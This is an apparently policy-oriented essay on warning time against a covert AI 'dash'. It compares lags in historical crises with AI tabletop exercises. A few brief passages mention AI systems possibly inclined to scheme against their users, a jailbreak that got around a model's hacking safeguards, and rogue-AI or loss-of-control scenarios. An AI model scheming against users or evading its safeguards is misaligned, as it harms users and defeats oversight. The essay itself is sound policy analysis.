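Honest officials could disagree for a long time even with the same evidence. Suppose inspectors find three unexplained gaps in China's chip records, and each gap is four times as likely if China has a covert project as if it does not. An official who initially put the chance of such a project at 10% should raise it to 88%, while one who started at 1% should raise it to 39%. These figures assume that the three gaps are independent. If carelessness at one warehouse caused them all, they count as one piece of evidence, and the estimates should be 31% and 4%.

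Some ambiguous signs would come from published research rather than a hidden site. A participant in the discussion of Plan A imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter, but standard tests do not show this. The American regulator is understaffed and busy with other complaints, and by the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, new tests suggest that AI systems trained with it may be more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to decide whether to threaten war over a disputed test result.

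The group describes similar failures in its appendix, where monitoring works and the evidence reaches the right people, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders underestimate a danger because they want their own project to succeed. Officials could make such mistakes several times during a 14-year covert project and still have time to correct them, but if a secret recursion takes six months, one delayed decision could use up all their warning time.

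## Past crises, from first warning to government action

The ten months of lags in the earlier examples are invented. Real crises give a better idea of how long governments take, because official histories and declassified records often date each step to the day and sometimes to the minute. Five of the seven cases below concern missiles, armies or nuclear facilities, and two concern AI. In each case, the other side's preparations take the place of the dash. Deciding where one lag ends and the next begins requires some judgment, because a warning that looks clear today was one report among many at the time.

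### Cuba, 1962

Around April 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Weapons shipments to the island increased in mid-July. American officials noticed and spent the summer arguing about their purpose. In late August they found sites for anti-aircraft missiles, which nobody had seen before outside Soviet-controlled territory. John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought nuclear missiles would follow. Almost everyone else thought the build-up was defensive.

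The first medium-range nuclear missiles reached the port of Mariel on September 15. Around the same time, the Kennedy administration cut back spy-plane flights over Cuba because China had shot down one such plane and the Soviet Union had protested about another. Officials relaxed the limits in early October after agents sent more reliable reports, but bad weather and bureaucratic delays held up the next flight until October 14. Analysts found three launch sites in its photographs the next day, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of October 16.

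Kennedy and his advisers then took less than a week to choose a response. They met in secret while he kept up his public appearances, including a campaign trip to Connecticut on October 17, according to the JFK Library. By October 20 the advisers had agreed on a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine, and Kennedy announced it on October 22. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on October 28.

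Kennedy could spend those days deliberating because he knew roughly how long he had. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the United States and Britain, had told them how long the missiles took to become operational after delivery. This persuaded Kennedy that he did not have to bomb the sites immediately.

The response was still too late by one measure, because all 24 medium-range launchers became operational between Kennedy's announcement and Khrushchev's retreat. That was at most 43 days after the first missiles landed, and the photographs had come on day 29. A blockade could not remove missiles already on the island, so the outcome depended on Khrushchev's willingness to take them home. A state that had just acquired a decisive AI system might have much less reason to give it up.

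### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, after weeks of warnings. A CIA historian's account in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney 2012) describes how much American agencies knew. By spring, CIA sources had seen parts of Syria's plan to attack the Golan Heights. In May, analysts judged in a formal estimate that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, might go to war to force the United States to act, even if he expected to lose.

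A report in mid-September described Syrian troop movements as preparations for war disguised as training. On September 29 the CIA circulated the outline of an assault by at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, for which brigade commanders already had their orders. Five days later the American agencies still judged a major war unlikely. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was confident that Egypt was about to attack, but according to Keeley (2023) the CIA did not accept its interpretation.

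Israel's own warnings began two to three weeks before the attack and came from a variety of sources, according to the Center for Israel Education's (2014) account of the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the war. One source was King Hussein of Jordan, who travelled to Israel in secret to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. Meir then went abroad and stayed in Austria a day longer than planned. She did not hold an assessment until she returned on October 3, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, and it concluded that war was unlikely.

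By October 5, five of the six senior military analysts who studied Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders did not know this, because they received only the official estimate. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took precautions anyway. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits him with putting the regular army on high alert that day and reinforcing the front lines, but considers these steps far from sufficient.

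The assessment lag ended on October 6. Meir's military secretary woke her by telephone at 3:50 a.m. with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, according to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. A highly placed Egyptian source had told the Mossad head that both armies would attack that day. The full report, which the archives have published in translation as *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, added that Egypt had moved two more divisions to the front within the past week. The archives say this single telegram changed the official view from "low probability" to near certainty.

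Meir met her defense minister, generals and senior colleagues at 8:05. They disagreed about how many reservists to call up, and she sided with Elazar, who wanted a large mobilization. Elazar also wanted to strike first to destroy the Syrian air force. Meir formally postponed that decision but in effect rejected it, because she expected to need American support and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. By 10:15 she was promising the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first. These decisions came between four and six and a half hours after the phone call.

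The attack came at 2 p.m., while the cabinet was still meeting. Ministers had been told to expect it at 6 p.m. That evening Elazar thought Israel would need two or three more days before it could counter-attack. Even if Meir had ordered the mobilization as soon as she was woken, most of the reservists would probably have arrived after the fighting began. Assessment had taken three weeks and the decision a few hours, so a faster decision could have saved very little of that time.

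### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. Seven months later, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials said it was a nuclear reactor and explained how they had found out. North Korean nuclear specialists had probably been working with Syria since 1997, and construction of the reactor began around 2001.

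American analysts received their first useful information in 2001. By 2003 they judged that the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was taking place. In 2005 they learned of a project in the east of the country, and a search of the area revealed a large building that they could not identify from the outside. They obtained conclusive evidence only in spring 2007, when they received dozens of photographs, some taken inside the building, that showed the parts of a reactor.

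The assessment lag was therefore about six years. The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it, and low confidence that Syria wanted it for weapons. They believed Syria did want it for weapons because they could think of no other use for the plutonium, but they had found no other parts of a weapons programme.

The same evidence led two allies, the United States and Israel, to different decisions. American officials considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to get the reactor dismantled. President George W. Bush later wrote that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies were willing to say that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel saw a threat to its existence and bombed the site on September 6. If the photographs arrived in April, the bombing came about five months later.

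By early August the builders had finished everything a satellite could see, and the Americans had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Israel used nearly all the time it had. It could take that long because the last stage of building a reactor, when the pipes and pump house it needs to run are put in place, is visible. An automated research project might reach the equivalent stage without any outward change.

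### Iran, 2002 to 2025

An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and international inspectors visited it the following February. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Governments confirmed within months that Iran was building an enrichment plant, but then argued for more than twenty years about Iran's intentions, because the same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

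In late 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. It resumed enrichment in 2006, and the United Nations Security Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal designed to keep it at least a year from having enough material for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

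Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The decision to use airstrikes came 22 years after the inspectors' first visit, but for most of that time governments thought they could wait. In 2007, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran had stopped part of its weapons work. An intelligence official at the Syria briefing complained that the press had misunderstood the estimate, since Iran had halted only warhead design and was still enriching uranium and building missiles. Sanctions, sabotage and the 2015 deal also delayed Iran's progress toward a weapon.

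Decisions sped up when somebody set a deadline. In spring 2025 President Trump gave Iran about 60 days to reach a new agreement, and he later pointed out that Israel had attacked on day 61. On June 19 the White House announced that he would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. American bombers struck on June 21, Washington time. The announcement may have been partly a ruse, and the public dates of such decisions can be wrong.

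The action lag is harder to measure. The bombs took hours to deliver, but American agencies disagreed about whether the bombing had delayed the programme by months or years.

### The Russian invasion of Ukraine

American intelligence agencies gave early and correct warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia massed troops near the border in spring 2021, withdrew some of them, and began a second build-up in the autumn. Within weeks, in October, American officials told President Biden that Russia was planning a large invasion. He sent the director of the CIA to Moscow in early November to warn against it, and by early December officials were describing a plan that involved up to 175,000 troops.

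Other governments took longer to act on the warnings. French and German officials saw much of the same evidence but doubted until February 2022 that Russia would attempt a full invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the attack began on February 24 and had to leave by road. Ukraine's government did not order a general mobilization until that day. An alliance may act on a warning no faster than its most doubtful member does, and a government seeking partners for a campaign against a rival's AI project would have the same difficulty.

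The United States had about four months of warning but did not try to stop the invasion by force. In December, Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. He approved extra weapons that month, and they began to arrive in late January. He also threatened severe sanctions, which he and his allies held back as a deterrent until Russia attacked. Officials had spent the winter designing the sanctions, so they could impose most of them within days, including a freeze on much of Russia's foreign reserves.

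Four months was ample time to decide, but the United States had no response that it was willing to use and that was strong enough to change Russia's plans. A positive response margin helps little if the government has already ruled out the action that would work.

### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 came close to the best American models of the time, apparently at a much lower cost. Senior officials of both the outgoing Biden and incoming Trump administrations said R1 surprised them, according to an article in the security news site The Cipher Brief, quoted in AI Frontiers. The article inferred that American intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned anyone of what DeepSeek had achieved.

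That inference may be unfair to the agencies. Officials who say they were surprised may have ignored a warning, and a classified one would not be on the public record. The company had also given public signs. It had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December, so anyone following the company had two months' notice. Even after R1's release, investors took a week to react, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on January 27.

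On the public evidence, DeepSeek had finished the project before senior officials understood it, so they had no warning time. They learned of the result because DeepSeek published it, and would have remained unaware for longer if the company had kept its model secret.

In April 2025, 11 weeks after R1's release, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. It reversed that requirement within months. The 11 weeks are not a clean measure of how long a government takes to decide on a response, because R1 was not an attempt at dominance, nobody in Washington had planned to stop it, and officials had been considering tighter limits before it appeared.

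### The order of June 12, 2026

The fastest decision on the list concerned Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. In early April 2026 the company unveiled a model called Mythos and said that its hacking skills made it too dangerous for general release. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other customers, so it switched both models off for everyone.

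The specific concern that led to the order reached officials on June 11, and they raised it with Anthropic the next day. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The same account says they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who spoke to him that day. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*) that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Either way, the matter had reached the top of the White House by the morning of Friday, June 12.

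Administration officials described the next hours to Cai and Haslett as a long effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to comply, with no earlier sign that the government saw a threat. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). After Jassy's call, the government took about a day to assess the threat and issue the order.

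A wider concern about Mythos was much older. Nolan reports that unease grew in the security agencies as Anthropic gave more companies access to the model. Before the order, the White House had also made a request about Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored this request because it had no legal force. On June 2 the president signed an executive order that set up classified testing of advanced models, which the think tank AEI calls the first sign of the government's new attitude. The lag was nearly ten weeks, counted from the unveiling in April.

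Other events may also have triggered the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of having used Mythos. An article on the dispute from the Council on Foreign Relations found no agreement on the cause. Some people blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, and others saw the order as part of the company's long quarrel with the administration over military uses of its models. If one of these was the real reason, the response time should be counted from before June 11, and the one-day figure measures only how long officials needed once they had an occasion to act.

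The evidence was thin. Anthropic said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the technique had uncovered a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to the law firm Steptoe, the model also showed in one case how a flaw could be exploited. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Officials lifted the controls on Mythos on June 26 and on Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had strengthened its filters and agreed to coordinate future launches with the government. During those 18 days, the two sides had time for the assessment that normally comes before a decision.

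This order was easier than an attack on a foreign project because the company was subject to American law, had announced the model itself, and obeyed within hours, and because nobody had to fear a war. Writing general rules has taken far longer. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models.

### The lags side by side

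The table gives the best estimate for each step. For the wars and nuclear projects, the detection step runs from the start of preparations to the first sign that analysts noticed, even if they misread it.

| Case | Detection lag | Assessment lag | Decision lag | Action lag | Time leaders thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | About 6 weeks | About 7 weeks | 4 to 6 days | 6 days | Days to weeks |
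| October 1973, Israel | Probably days | 2 to 3 weeks | 4 to 6½ hours | 2 to 3 days, as planned | 14 hours |
| Al-Kibar, Israel and US | Up to 4 years | About 6 years | About 5 months (Israel) | Hours | Months |
| Iran, 2002–2025 | At least a year | 6 months to confirm the plant; decades on its purpose | Almost 4 years to sanctions, 22 to airstrikes | Hours to strike; effect disputed | Usually a year or more |
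| Ukraine, US | Weeks | Weeks | About 2 months for extra weapons | About a month for weapons; days for sanctions | Months |
| DeepSeek-R1, US | Unknown | 2 months or more from the first public sign | 11 weeks, if the chip limits were a response | Not applicable | No deadline |
| Anthropic order, US | 2 days after launch | Under a day | Under a day | Hours | Hours, by their own choice |

Assessment was the longest of the last three steps in Cuba, in 1973 and at al-Kibar. Most of the time passed before leaders had a firm judgment, which is what matters when calculating whether rivals can respond to a dash before it finishes. The next section explains why analysts and leaders discount warnings.

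### Whether decisions stretch to fill the time

The figures in the decision column range from hours to decades, so governments do not need a fixed time to decide. They took longest when leaders thought they had the most time. Meir believed she had 14 hours and used between 30% and 45% of them. Kennedy had enough time for several days of argument and used it. Israel waited until the Syrian reactor was almost ready. This pattern suggests that governments would decide faster in a fast AI crisis, perhaps within days.

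The invented example shows how much this would help. Keep the detection lag at four months, the assessment lag at two and the action lag at one. Leaders then have *D* − 6 months left when they receive a firm judgment. Suppose they spend a share *f* of that time on the decision. The response margin is

(1 − *f*)(*D* − 6) − 1.

The table compares this with a government that always takes three months.

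| Length of the dash | Margin if the decision always takes 3 months | Margin if leaders use half the time left | Margin if leaders use 90% of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | −3 months | −0.5 months | −0.9 months |
| 8 months | −2 months | 0 | −0.8 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 2 months | −0.4 months |
| 18 months | 8 months | 5 months | 0.2 months |

Leaders who use half the time left can only just stop an eight-month dash, while those who always take three months can stop a dash only if it lasts at least ten. Deciding faster when less time is left brings only a modest gain because detection and assessment have already used up most of the time. The last column shows that leaders who wait almost until the deadline, as Israel did in 2007, can waste a long warning and fail to stop a dash that a government acting sooner would have stopped easily.

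Waiting also requires a good estimate of the deadline. Kennedy had Penkovsky's timetable, and in 2007 analysts could watch the builders finish the pipes. Meir had an excellent source but still lost four of her 14 hours because the attack came early. In the AI example, suppose leaders think a dash will last 12 months when it will last eight. At month 6 they believe they have six months left and take three to decide. Their order goes out a month after the rival has finished. Estimates of how long a recursion would take range from days to years, so errors of this size seem likely.

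The assessment lag probably would not shrink in the same way. Leaders hurry once they believe they face a deadline, but analysts first have to establish that one exists. Israel's analysts had no reason to work to a deadline of October 6 until a spy told them about it. In the summer of 1962, most American analysts saw no urgency because they thought they were watching a defensive build-up. Analysts would be equally unhurried if an AI recursion looked like ordinary commercial work.

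Some of these decisions may also have been quick because they were easier. Calling up reservists, announcing a blockade and sending an order to an American company are far less drastic than bombing another country. When Meir had only hours, she approved the mobilization and turned down the attack. The two listed cases in which a government bombed a rival's project took five months and 22 years, and neither rival had nuclear weapons. In the Cuban case the rival did have them, and Kennedy chose a blockade although McCone and others advised him to bomb the sites. In none of these cases did a government decide within days to attack a project on a nuclear power's territory, which MAIM might require the United States or China to do.

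Leaders would find it easier to approve a cyberattack than an airstrike, and they could do so in advance. The sanctions on Russia are the best evidence that preparation helps. Officials used a long warning to make choices they would otherwise have had to make in the first week of the war. But they knew which country they were dealing with and roughly what it was about to do. A government preparing for an unknown AI project would have to guess at both.

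Acting quickly can also do harm. The order against Anthropic took a day to issue and lasted 18 days, and the harm was mostly commercial. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese data center on evidence of the same quality, it could not undo the damage by reversing its decision.

### The cases nobody can count

These seven crises are a poor sample. Historians write about 1962 and 1973 because the first came close to nuclear war and the second was a famous failure of intelligence. They seldom write books about cases in which analysts understood a warning within a week and passed it to an official who dealt with it quietly, so the table probably overstates the usual assessment lag.

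The table probably understates the detection lag because it can't include programmes that rivals never found. Some that they found late came to light by luck. Israel missed Libya's purchases from the nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. It reportedly discovered the Syrian reactor only because that failure made it review all its intelligence on nuclear programmes in the region. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for about 15 years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and revealed its scale. A table compiled before these discoveries would have omitted both programmes.

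The table also omits false alarms and their cost. Penney notes that Sadat had threatened war several times in the two years before he started one, and that the Arab armies had held similar exercises in earlier years. Analysts who dismissed those threats had been right each time. A government that shortened its assessment lag enough to be ready on October 6 might have mobilized for nothing several times before.

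Hindsight can also change the date of the first warning. In the Syrian case, analysts reread older reports after 2001 and realised that the cooperation with North Korea had begun around 1997. Counting from the earliest report that makes sense in retrospect lengthens the assessment lag by up to four years, though nobody in 1997 could have known that there was anything to assess. An inquiry into a missed AI dash would presumably also find such reports, perhaps of a strange electricity bill or a scientist who stopped publishing, among thousands that meant nothing.

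## Studies and simulations of how governments respond to warning

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) showed how hard it had been to pick out the reports that mattered before the Japanese attack of December 1941, even though such reports are easy to identify once a disaster has happened. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year, yet the attack took the American fleet by surprise.

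### Signals and noise

Wohlstetter called evidence of the real danger "signals" and evidence that pointed elsewhere "noise". Several government agencies held some of the signals, but nobody combined them, and other reports suggested that Japan would attack farther south or in Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of the evidence, and secrecy rules kept some of it from people who could have used it. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier false alarms had also made the United States less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

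Signs of an AI dash would come amid even more noise, because the dash would resemble ordinary commercial work. Secrecy could do more harm than it did in 1941, since many of the engineers who could explain a stolen fragment of code have no security clearance, and many cleared officials could not tell whether the code mattered. But analysts would have fewer places to watch, because only a few companies have enough computing power for a dash, whereas Japan might have struck almost anywhere in the Pacific.

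In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought a greater danger than misreading signals was "a poverty of expectations", meaning that governments watch for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. Intelligence agencies have decades of practice in looking for missiles but none in looking for a company that has automated its research, and their political leaders may never ask for the evidence.

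### Waiting to be sure

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the problem from the analyst's side. Cynthia Grabo worked for the Watch Committee, a group of American agencies that looked for signs of enemy attack from 1950 to 1975. Its analysts checked incoming reports against lists of steps that an enemy would probably take before a war, such as calling up reservists.

Grabo treats a warning as a belief that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. Officials find different evidence convincing, and a judgment often becomes weaker as more of them have to agree on it. In the crises she knew, the most accurate judgments often came from a minority within each agency. Daily reporting can also mislead leaders because it concentrates on the latest news, although the decisive fact may have arrived months earlier. New signs sometimes stop appearing in the last ten days or two weeks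 before an attack, and leaders may then think the danger is passing.

Both delays seem likely with an AI project. Specialists disagree about what a high test score implies about an AI system's ability to do research, so a joint assessment of a rival's progress could be too vague to use. A laboratory might also go quiet once its dash had begun. The lists would be harder to adapt, because analysts know from many past preparations for war that armies need fuel, ammunition and bridges, whereas no country has yet carried out a full intelligence recursion. Any list of its early signs would be partly guesswork. An agency could improve its guesses by studying how companies at home automate their research and looking for the same changes abroad.

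Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, calls it an axiom that a warning is useless until it reaches the decision-maker and convinces him. She recalls an analyst pointing out that colleagues using these lists had correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's later intervention. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them.

The standard of proof leaders set can matter as much as the quality of the evidence. Schelling, in a foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), blames people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, criticises military plans that count on unmistakable warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats warning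 as a decision problem in which an analyst who has seen some signals can alert a leader now or wait to learn more.

To see the downside of waiting, suppose analysts initially think there is a 2% chance that a project is a dash. Each month brings one new sign that is twice as likely if the project is a dash as if it is harmless, so the odds that it is a dash double every month.

| Confidence that leaders require | Months of signs needed | Chance that the warning is false |
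|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 75% |
| 50% | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 9% |

In the earlier example, detection takes four months, the decision three and action one. A 12-month dash leaves four months for assessment, so leaders could respond in time only by acting on a warning that has a three-in-four chance of being false. With an 18-month dash, they would have ten months for assessment and could wait until they were 90% sure. A good spy inside the company could provide evidence much faster, but leaders would have to rely on a single source.

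### Leaders who have been warned

Even a convincing warning may not lead to action. Betts (1982), in *Surprise Attack*, describes many victims that had plenty of warning but missed chances to react. In 1941 Joseph Stalin had abundant evidence that Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union, but he believed he could avert the attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. A leader who fears that responding will provoke an attack delays the decision to respond.

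Under MAIM, leaders would have much better reasons for such a fear. Stalin hesitated to prepare his own army's defenses, while a president who suspected a dash would have to consider damaging another country's property. A disputed red line would also give the president an excuse to wait.

Officials also have personal reasons to wait. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* argues that an official who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors, so the system rewards caution that officials can justify later. It also says that decision-makers vary widely in how well they understand warnings expressed as probabilities. A warning about an AI project might give a 30% chance that the rival has automated its research, along with an even less certain forecast of what would follow.

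Psychology may not be the whole explanation, though. INSS (2024), an Israeli institute for national security studies, points out that strategic surprises at the start of 20th-century wars succeeded every time. The victims differed in how open-minded their leaders were and how prone their officials were to groupthink, so these differences cannot explain the outcome. Missing cases weaken this argument, because a state that calls off an attack after losing the element of surprise starts no war for historians to count. Still, the argument is a reason to doubt that better-trained analysts alone would shorten the delays.

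Some warnings succeed only in part. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes a typology to replace the usual division into success and failure. Partial success matters for AI because a weak warning could persuade a government to prepare a cyberattack but not to launch it, which would save time if better evidence arrived.

### After detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what a government would do after it caught a rival cheating. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator who expected the gains to outweigh the consequences. He developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961.

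Iklé expected the violator to try to discourage, get around or endure the response. He doubted that world opinion would do much, because people forget quickly, and he thought the injured country might not want to endanger policies it considered more important. Military measures could restore the balance that had existed before the agreement. But a violator that expects only a return to that balance has little to lose, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. It gains if nobody notices the cheating and is no worse off than before if somebody does. Iklé therefore wanted governments to be ready to go further, which meant spending more on defense and accepting a more dangerous competition.

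Roberts adds that allies might not believe the evidence, a source of delay Iklé had not expected. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" allegations), but failed to convince many of its allies. In 1998 it bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the plant had worked on weapons. Roberts suspects that some governments prefer arguing about evidence to acting on it. They have the most room to argue where the rules are unclear, as with biological research, which treaties permit for defense but not for attack.

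AI research has the same ambiguity, and a government might be unable to publish its best evidence if it came from a spy. Iklé's problem could also be worse with AI than with nuclear tests. A country caught testing a bomb could expect its rivals to test theirs, but if an AI dash succeeded, rivals might be unable to restore the balance.

MAIM avoids part of the problem, because a government that sabotages a data center in secret does not have to persuade its allies or the public first. It still has to convince its own leaders, and it will probably have to show its evidence if the sabotage is discovered.

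### Simulated AI crises

Nobody has yet faced a real AI dash, so researchers have begun to simulate the response. In a tabletop exercise, players act as officials or companies and react to a made-up crisis. RAND has the largest published programme. According to Girven, who helps run it, RAND had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 hours of play counted across all players. That is about 13 players a session. RAND usually asks them to act as the president's senior national security advisers, who discuss options prepared by their staffs and recommend what to do.

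Two Moonshots is the exercise closest to the subject of warning time, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. RAND has used the same format for other crises, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took the format to three European governments, as reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In two other games, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 exercise, players compete over a longer period.

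| Exercise | Players | Runs | What they faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Advisers to the US president | 6 | China's plan to build AGI within 12 months, then an American company's claim to have it |
| Robot Insurgency | Advisers to the US president | 4 | A crisis caused by rogue AI |
| Viral Uplift | 119 in total, some of them senior officials | 10 | AI that makes biological threats more accessible |
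| RAND's European exercises | 15 to 20 senior officials each, acting as a cabinet | 3 | Criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |
| Intelligence Rising | Teams playing the US, China and AI companies | 43 over four years | A long race to advanced AI |
| AI 2027 | People playing governments, companies, the public and the AI systems | About 25 before the scenario came out | An intelligence explosion |

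In Two Moonshots, players learned from American intelligence at the start that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme with a 12-month goal. They therefore had no detection lag, and a real government would be very lucky to get such an exact warning so early. The players still disagreed about how much time they had. Some doubted that the Chinese timetable was technically realistic, and the answer also depended on what each player meant by AGI.

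In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help. The company wanted to cooperate, but the players still had to judge whether its claim was true. A foreign government would have to make the same judgment about a company that was trying to hide whether it had crossed the threshold.

Players often recommended investing more capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving American laboratories access to sensitive government data. Most of these measures would take effect slowly. A gigawatt-scale data center takes at least a year to build, so one started in response to the warning would probably open after the 12 months were over. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures, which they could carry out only by bypassing the government's usual procedures.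 Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The same warning led to opposite recommendations, as it did for the United States and Israel over Syria's reactor.

Longer games add sabotage and bargaining. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw teams reach international agreements that proved fragile, and found that much depended on whether laboratories could protect themselves from hackers. In one version of the AI 2027 exercise, the player representing China had to treat both a loss of control over AI and American dominance as unacceptable. A participant in one of these games thought China had played too cautiously and might have done better by pressing hard for a deal early on.

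MIRI's critique of MAIM describes sabotage that its writer saw in the AI 2027 exercise and in a game it calls Superintelligence Rising. The United States and China often secretly attacked each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. The writer had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes could halt AI development.

Slowing a rival might still give a government enough time. If constant sabotage halved the speed of a six-month dash, the dash would last 12 months, and a government with ten months of lags would have 2 months to spare instead of being 4 months late. But the sabotage would have to start before the dash. It would also lose its value as a signal, because a rival that suffered a small cyberattack every month couldn't tell which one was meant as a warning.

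### What a room of players can show

The exercises are most useful for finding out what information leaders would want but lack. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Those in Robot Insurgency asked for faster analysis and a detailed plan drawn up before the crisis. Real officials would probably have the same gaps, since the questions in RAND's scenarios are about things that no government yet knows how to measure.

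Exercises cannot show how many weeks a government would take to respond. Players in a two-hour session must make a recommendation by the end of it, whereas real advisers can ask for another study or wait for the next meeting. Players also know they have come to discuss an AI crisis, so they don't have to notice it among dozens of other problems. They can't lose their jobs or start a war by choosing badly, so they lack the personal incentives that make officials wait. Girven describes the aim of RAND's sessions as "not prediction but preparedness".

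Organisers also decide many of the results in advance. A referee has to rule on whether a cyberattack works and how long a damaged project takes to recover, so if the referee thinks sabotage can only delay projects, it will never stop one in the game. There have also been few games. If nobody halted a project in ten independent games with perfectly realistic rules, the true chance of halting one could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% standard.

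Better exercises could test warning time directly by giving some groups 12 months' notice of a dash and others three, then comparing their choices. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends games that vary warning time and the risk of escalation. In CSIS's own wargame, an AI agent played China, and CSIS thinks it imitated Beijing well. Organisers could run such a game hundreds of times, but they couldn't check whether China's leaders would act as the agent did in a crisis that has never happened.

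More of the people who would face a real crisis are now taking part in these exercises. In May 2026, RAND and Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, brought together senior security officials from six American agencies, congressional staff and leaders of several AI laboratories for a "cyber surprise" exercise (Sunnylands, 2026). Officials who have already met the right engineer could save days in an emergency, even if the exercise does not predict what they would decide.

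### Deciding faster without deciding wrongly

If leaders agreed on a trigger in advance, they would not have to debate their red line during a dash. Proctor (2024), who reviewed the research on warning for America's National Intelligence University, writes that one of the basic purposes of a warning is to prompt specific decisions. But leaders would have to choose the trigger before they knew what a dash looked like. A rival that discovered the trigger could stay just below it, and a faulty reading could set off an attack on a harmless project.

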